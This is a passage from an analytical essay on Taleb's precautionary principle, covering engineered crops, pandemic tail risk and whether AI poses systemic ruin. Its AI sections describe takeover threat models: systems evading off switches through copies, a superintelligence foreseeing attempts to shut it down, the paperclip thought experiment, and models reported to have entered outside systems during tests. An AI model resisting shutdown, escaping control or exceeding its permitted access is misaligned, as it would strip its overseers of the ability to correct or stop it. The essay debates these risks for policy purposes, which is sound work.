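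Defenders of engineered crops also point to the potatoes and tomatoes that Europeans brought home from the Americas without an environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues answer that these plants had developed through gradual local tinkering, and that any serious harm they did would have stopped them from spreading. But the plants had developed in the Americas, and a long history in one environment does not guarantee safety in another. A virus with a long history in monkeys, for example, can be very dangerous in people.

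Biologists sometimes ask risk managers such as Taleb whether they know any biology. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. They add, with some justification, that geneticists have little training in the medical and environmental consequences of genetic changes. But the roulette comparison works only because anyone can count the wheel's pockets. If nobody could count them, and people disagreed about whether one of them meant ruin, the carpenter would be the right person to ask.

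The last reply concerns hunger. Taleb and colleagues call the appeal to famine deceitful, and liken it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and note that the United States was turning more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, enough to feed two thirds of a billion people. They are also unpersuaded by golden rice, which is engineered to supply a precursor of vitamin A, because ordinary vitamin fortification is an alternative. These are good reasons to doubt that the world needs engineered crops to avoid famine, but they don't show that the alternatives are safe. Novella points out that feeding seven billion people by other means also takes land, fertiliser and pesticide, and a ban on engineered crops might increase the risks from using them.

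### The coronavirus note of January 2020

On 26 January 2020, four days before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, the New England Complex Systems Institute issued a short note on the coronavirus, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*. China had restricted the travel of tens of millions of people, but cases had already appeared in many countries. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) argued in the note that early estimates of the virus's death rate and spread were probably too low. Deaths lag behind diagnoses, so the death rate looks smaller than it is. The average number of people each patient infects depends heavily on a few superspreaders, who may not show up in early data. Past epidemics are a poor guide to how fast a new one will spread because people now travel much more.

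Norman and colleagues advised governments to restrict mobility early in the outbreak, when the virus was least understood, and to cut contacts drastically through collective boundaries and changes in social behaviour. They expected mass infection to overwhelm contact tracing and the isolation of individual patients. They wrote that reducing mobility would cost something in the short term, but that failing to do so would "eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one.

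Nobody proposes a pandemic, so nobody can bear the burden of showing that it is safe. Norman and colleagues use the principle here to demand action instead of forbidding it. The travel limits they call for are still the kind of action they favoured in 2014, since such limits are barriers against the spread of a shock.

The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population. The harm was systemic, but it wasn't ruin. Norman and colleagues had said that humanity would very probably survive any single pandemic, and that the danger came from repeated pandemics. They also warned that growing travel was bringing the world close to a point where extinction becomes certain. To support this warning, they cite a mathematical model of predators and prey,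 which is much weaker evidence than the observed spread of a virus.

### How fat is the tail?

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. By their central estimates, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu account for about three quarters of the deaths.

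They model the tail as a power law, in which the probability that an epidemic kills at least $x$ people falls, for large $x$, roughly as

$$P(X \ge x) \propto x^{-1/\xi}$$

A larger $\xi$ means a fatter tail, and the average is infinite when $\xi$ is 1 or more. Cirillo and Taleb estimate $\xi$ at 1.62. At that value, the chance that an epidemic kills at least ten times some large number of people is about a quarter of the chance that it kills at least that number.

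Real death tolls can't have an infinite average, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fit the tail on that new scale, and convert the result back. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, this gives an expected toll of 20.1 million, against 13.9 million from simply averaging the recorded tolls. To allow for bad historical data, they varied every death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 simulated copies of the data, and randomly deleted between one and seven epidemics in another 10,000. The estimate of $\xi$ consistently stayed above 1. But its standard error is 0.52, so the true value could plausibly be below 1, and they concede in a footnote that with more data the average might turn out to be finite.

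The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same list in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, could explain the data equally well. A power law is adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, but the log-normal fits significantly better once the smaller ones are included. Simulated log-normal samples also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average.

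Pandemics stay in the fourth quadrant with either curve, because the log-normal is subexponential and so counts as fat-tailed by the boundary in the 2014 paper. But Corral's result weakens the claim that the average is useless in principle. Neither curve shows that a pandemic could kill everyone. The worst event on the list, the Black Death, killed about a third of the people then alive, and any estimate beyond that is extrapolation.

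### The dispute with John Ioannidis

In March 2020 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about the virus without reliable data. The International Institute of Forecasters arranged for him and Taleb to publish their views side by side, and described their disagreement in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). Ioannidis thought that decisions costing billions needed better information, and that forecasters had failed by being too pessimistic. Taleb thought it was a mistake to base policy on single-number forecasts, and wanted all efforts to go into stopping the spread.

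Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, explain why single point forecasts of epidemics go wrong. An epidemic grows exponentially at first, so a small error in the growth rate becomes an enormous error in the number of cases. At a continuous growth rate of 10% a day, an outbreak is about 400 times as large after 60 days, and at 15% it is about 8,100 times as large. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that "point forecasts are close to useless", but added that forecasting whole distributions is really hard. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

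Ioannidis and his co-authors had also calculated that, in 17 of 24 badly hit places, the daily risk of dying from the virus for people under 65 matched that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reject the figure, but their main answer is that accidents don't spread, a point the 2014 paper made about crossing the road. Someone deciding whether to go to work can sensibly compare the two risks, but a government can't, because each infection may lead to many more.

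The two sides are more evenly matched on selection bias. Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that the list of 72 epidemics leaves out tens of millions of small outbreaks that killed only a few people. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo reply that the study was about large epidemics, and that they used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics designed for studying extremes. That defends their estimate of the tail, but a government facing a new virus in its first weeks doesn't know whether the outbreak will reach 1,000 deaths. SARS and MERS, two earlier coronaviruses, are missing from the list because they didn't reach that number. The list gives some idea of how bad a large epidemic might get, but not of how often an early alarm will turn out to be false.

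False alarms matter less if the early response is cheap, and Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo say it is. They favour quarantines for travellers, limits on superspreading events, and face masks, and describe lockdowns as a consequence of not having acted sooner. They also argue that the disease itself does much of the economic damage, since restaurant visits fell sharply in Sweden without an enforced lockdown. This reasoning is sensible, but it is a comparison of costs and benefits and does not depend on the precautionary principle.

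In the pandemic debate, both sides accepted that the virus could spread, because doctors could watch it pass from patient to patient. The two sides could therefore focus on what to do and when. The debate over engineered crops rarely reaches that stage. Genes do escape into wild plants, but nobody has set out the steps by which an escaped gene would cause ecosystems or the food supply to collapse worldwide. Whether to apply the principle therefore depends almost entirely on how plausible one finds a chain of events that nobody has observed.

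## Does AI belong with local harm or systemic ruin?

Taleb sees a threat of ruin in engineered crops but not in AI. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Joseph Walker in September 2024, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. He saw no immediate reason to think that AI would reproduce itself, "given a robot cannot climb stairs". He also said that people can shut down a computer, and then it no longer affects them. He thought it strange that people who couldn't understand the threat from engineered crops were now obsessing over AI.

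Walker asked what should happen if AI automated AI research and so made itself smarter. Taleb said nobody can "put constraints ahead of time on research". He wanted to see first whether AI could do this, and if it could, constraints could follow. In February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he did warn about AI, but as an investment, saying that the rise in AI stocks depended too much on a few firms.

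### Stairs, off switches and self-improvement

The remark about stairs was already out of date in 2024, because companies were selling robots that could climb them. But these robots are still far from a colony of robots building more robots, which Taleb thought people feared.

But Walker told Taleb that most people who think about AI risk don't see robotics as the limit. Taleb's own 2014 test supports Walker, because it is based on whether harm can spread through connections, and software can spread through a network without a robot body.

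In Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that an off switch works for a single computer but may not work for AI. AI runs in the cloud in many copies, they write, so it isn't clear what anyone would unplug, and a superintelligent system would foresee every attempt to cut off its power. The claim about superintelligence is a guess about machines nobody has built, but the problem with copies is true of ordinary software. Once a developer lets people download a model, nobody can recall all the copies, much as nobody can recall a gene from wild plants. Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has already done, and Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had entered real outside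 systems during tests.

It is harder to say whether AI now automates AI research. AI can write code for the next model while people still choose the experiments and check the results, and it isn't obvious how much of the work AI must do before it counts as automating research. Taleb didn't name a measure, so someone following his advice wouldn't know whether it was time for constraints.

### Can precaution wait for a warning?

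Taleb and his co-authors argued in 2014 that evidence of ruin comes too late, so people should judge a risk by how its harm could spread. Earlier in the same interview, he repeated to Walker that a process counts as fat-tailed until we understand it well enough to rule out extreme events. He included anything that multiplies, such as a contagion, in this category. AI that builds better AI would fit too, because it would also multiply.

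In Taleb's defence, he is waiting for an early sign of ruin, not the ruin itself. He asked Walker to let him know "once AI starts multiplying", and his coronavirus note of January 2020 also came after the virus had started to spread. This approach works if people can see the sign and still have time to act. Doctors could count coronavirus patients, but if a company's AI started to improve itself, outsiders would mostly have to rely on what the company told them, and nobody knows how much time they would have.

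Taleb also distinguishes between research and release, since he opposes releasing engineered organisms into nature but not studying how to make them. Walker agreed that the two must be treated differently, because otherwise we would have to go back and burn Mendel's pea plants. The distinction makes sense for crops, since a plant in a sealed greenhouse can't cross with its wild relatives. It works less well for viruses, because a dangerous one can accidentally escape from a laboratory.

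AI is more like the virus. A model under test can reach outside systems if someone has connected it to the internet, and a company can use one model to build the next without releasing either. So the line should probably depend on whether a system can affect the outside world, whatever its developer calls the activity. Most research would still be unconstrained. Release would remain a serious step, especially for downloadable models, because it is hard to reverse.

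### Danger without intelligence

In *What is to be done?*, a summary of a talk, Taleb's co-author Rupert Read doubts that anyone will create a genuine superintelligence and says AI systems have less purpose of their own than an amoeba. But he thinks they speed up several dangers at once, including disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and dangerous synthetic biology. He thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI consciously driving these crises and probably underrate the danger from those who gain money and power from AI.

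Read's argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, so doubts about superintelligence don't affect it. His claim that AI can't really act on the physical world is hard to defend, since AI already steers cars and robots. The larger difficulty is that many technologies, including cheap computing and air travel, also speed up other dangers, and a principle that covered them all would no longer be narrow. Read's list may be a better guide to where barriers should go, for example between AI and the command of nuclear weapons.

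### The case for treating AI as a risk of ruin

Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to have to prove that their AI is safe before they deploy it, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous. They also argue that no such proof is possible for AI that improves itself. To control a superintelligent system, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and check both the explanations and the predictions. But we can't explain how present systems reach their decisions, and anyone who could predict a superintelligence would have to be as intelligent as it is. That would leave only probable safety, which they call unacceptable when the stakes are so high, so they call for a pause.

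The step about prediction is too quick, because control might need only a few reliable predictions about what a system can't do. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win, and can keep the champion in the room by locking the door. Demanding more than probable safety would also rule out every technology, because nobody can be certain that any technology is safe. And if building superintelligence is Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber", as Hunt and Yampolskiy write, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would forbid it too. The precautionary principle changes the decision only when the risk is small or unknown.

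In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Criminal courts place the heavier burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price places the heavier burden on those who dismiss the danger of AI, because dismissing a real danger would be far worse than taking a false one seriously.

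Price also suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. One ten-millionth of eight billion people is 800, so a risk of this size amounts to 800 expected deaths, counting only people now alive. A medical AI could easily save more lives than that, so the bound looks much less strict than it sounds, unless one also counts future generations or gives extinction extra weight. Taleb and his co-authors would reject any such bound, since they allow no benefit to justify a risk of ruin.

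Most public warnings concern much larger risks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). A 1% chance is 100,000 times Price's bound.

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from gambling in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. If the chance of winning is $p$ and each dollar staked wins $b$ dollars, the fraction to stake is

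$$f = p - \frac{1-p}{b}$$

For the fair coin toss that triples the stake or loses it, $p$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 2, so a gambler should stake a quarter of their money each time. Their wealth then typically grows by about 6% per toss, while a gambler who stakes everything soon has nothing. Alexander thinks civilisation should take most good bets on new technology and was too cautious about nuclear power. But he thinks it should never stake everything on one bet, and he fears advanced AI could be such a bet.

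Taleb also mentioned the Kelly criterion to Walker, as one way to show why people can reasonably refuse a favourable bet. But the criterion maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It therefore assumes that losing everything is infinitely bad, which brings back the problems with infinite harm. The criterion also assumes that the gambler can choose the size of the stake, and nobody can stake only a quarter of humanity on a superintelligence. People can, however, make the stake smaller by building barriers that would keep a failure local.

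### Is the route to ruin too speculative?

Critics of these arguments often ask how the ruin would happen. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and how vulnerable that value is. The value exposed is clearly every human life, but he complains that people name the hazard only as "AI", which is far too imprecise.

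Taleb and his co-authors would answer that connections can show a risk to be systemic before anyone knows the specific harm. That answer was incomplete for banks and crops, because one still has to know what carries the harm and how big the shock could be. Those who fear AI do at least describe some of the steps toward harm: an AI improves itself, people lose control of it, and it takes resources that people need. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and the later steps are much vaguer than the first.

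The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi also rejects the first step. She calls self-improvement "purely speculative", because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that if we had to describe an invention exactly before taking it seriously, we could never take any future invention seriously. He quotes Taleb's remark in *The Black Swan* that anyone who could predict the wheel would already know what a wheel looks like, and so how to build one. Häggström's reply shows that self-improving AI could arrive even though nobody can yet say exactly how it would work, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

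The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls past predictions of catastrophe, including warnings after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence that the dangers were unreal, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, doesn't take the talk of extinction within ten years seriously, but concedes that people who dismiss doomsday predictions will be wrong exactly once. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, and argues that constant attention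 to it has made AI's present harms worse.

Delaying AI could also do harm, because AI could improve medicine and public services, and people may die while they wait for it. Under the 2014 principle, these deaths would not justify taking any risk of ruin, because society as a whole would recover from them. That is hard to accept if the risk is tiny. Even someone who accepts this could object to delay if AI were needed to prevent some other ruin, as with the asteroid that only a new technology can deflect.

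### One release or all of them

Whether AI triggers the precautionary principle can also depend on how many decisions a regulator considers together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma. One slightly more advanced AI system adds very little to the chance of extinction, so if a regulator considers only that system, the risk is too small to trigger precaution, while the benefits are significant. If the regulator considers all such systems together, the risk may well be large enough.

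Stefánsson's regulator had the same problem with chemicals that were each acceptable but too risky together. With AI, the company whose system takes the total risk over the limit can fairly say that its system is no more dangerous than the first. In practice the limit will also be vague, as Thoma points out, so no single system will clearly cross it.

Vredenburgh says that the principle itself doesn't specify which scope to use. We also can't find a policy that is right on every scope, because the narrow one favours going ahead and the wide one favours caution. She expects the choice to depend on culture and politics, and the slow response to climate change makes her pessimistic about whether politicians will choose the wide scope.

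The 2014 version of the principle partly avoids this problem because it has no lower limit. Any genuine risk of ruin counts, even from a single system. But Taleb and his co-authors dismiss some risks as far-fetched, and the risk from one more chatbot could easily seem so on its own. Their argument about repeated exposures also favours the wide scope. Taleb made the same point to Walker about cigarettes, saying one has to look at "the activity, not an episode", since nobody smokes only once. This reasoning seems to apply to AI too, where waiting until one particular system starts to multiply would mean judging episodes.

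It seems better to group together the AI systems that could cause ruin in the same way, such as those that can copy or improve themselves. Grouping all AI together would be too broad, since it would include spam filters and chess programs.

### Sudden and gradual ruin

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to extinction or permanent decline. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event. One of her examples is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips kills humans because they might switch it off and it can use their atoms. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. Together they weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

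A decisive risk belongs in the fourth quadrant, where harm is systemic and fat-tailed, because a single event would outweigh everything before it. An accumulative risk is harder to place. Each harm looks local and would fall in the first or third quadrant. Over a quiet period, the harms together look systemic but thin-tailed, which puts them in the second quadrant, where Taleb and his co-authors advise only calculating the risks. But if Kasirzadeh is right about the final collapse, the whole process belongs in the fourth. Economists misread the Great Moderation in the same way before 2008.

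Decisive and accumulative risk are two routes to ruin, not two kinds of technology. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of decisive risk because a few leaders could start it on purpose, while Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the slow build-up of nuclear weapons.

The routes call for different precautions. A serious accident might persuade governments to ban dangerous AI, but Vredenburgh doubts that this would work for accumulative risks. Before 2008, banks held less and less cash in reserve but could borrow from one another, so few failed and regulators had little warning until the whole system was weak. She suggests testing how much strain society can take, much as central banks now run stress tests. Waiting for an accident is also a poor plan for decisive risks, since the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without ending everything. A regulator who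 left safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims as a mere means.

### What the principle would ask for

The 2014 principle would leave most AI to ordinary risk management. If a chatbot gives one customer bad advice, the harm is local. For systems that might copy or improve themselves beyond human control, the principle would require near-certainty that they are safe before they could affect the outside world. It would also support barriers, such as keeping these systems off the internet and not letting banks, hospitals and armies all depend on the same model.

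The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, comes close to this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Like the 2014 principle, it requires evidence of safety first. It restricts development as well as release, which Taleb refused to do in the interview. It also adds the demand for public support, since in the 2014 paper popularity doesn't make a risk of ruin acceptable.

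A milder policy would let development continue but require risk assessments and outside testing, and give governments power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next. This is closer to risk management than to the 2014 principle, because work would normally go ahead unless someone found a reason to stop it. But the waiting period would address the event Taleb wanted to watch for and give people some time to respond. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly evaluators can find a dangerous flaw.

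Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They use a broad version of the principle, like the one in the Rio Declaration, rather than the 2014 version. They note that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, do not directly address extinction.

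The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more broadly than Taleb and his co-authors do. It covers serious effects of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread widely. The harm doesn't have to be permanent. A model that disrupted elections across Europe could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if every country later recovered. A company could also comply with the Act with far less proof of safety than the 2014 principle demands.
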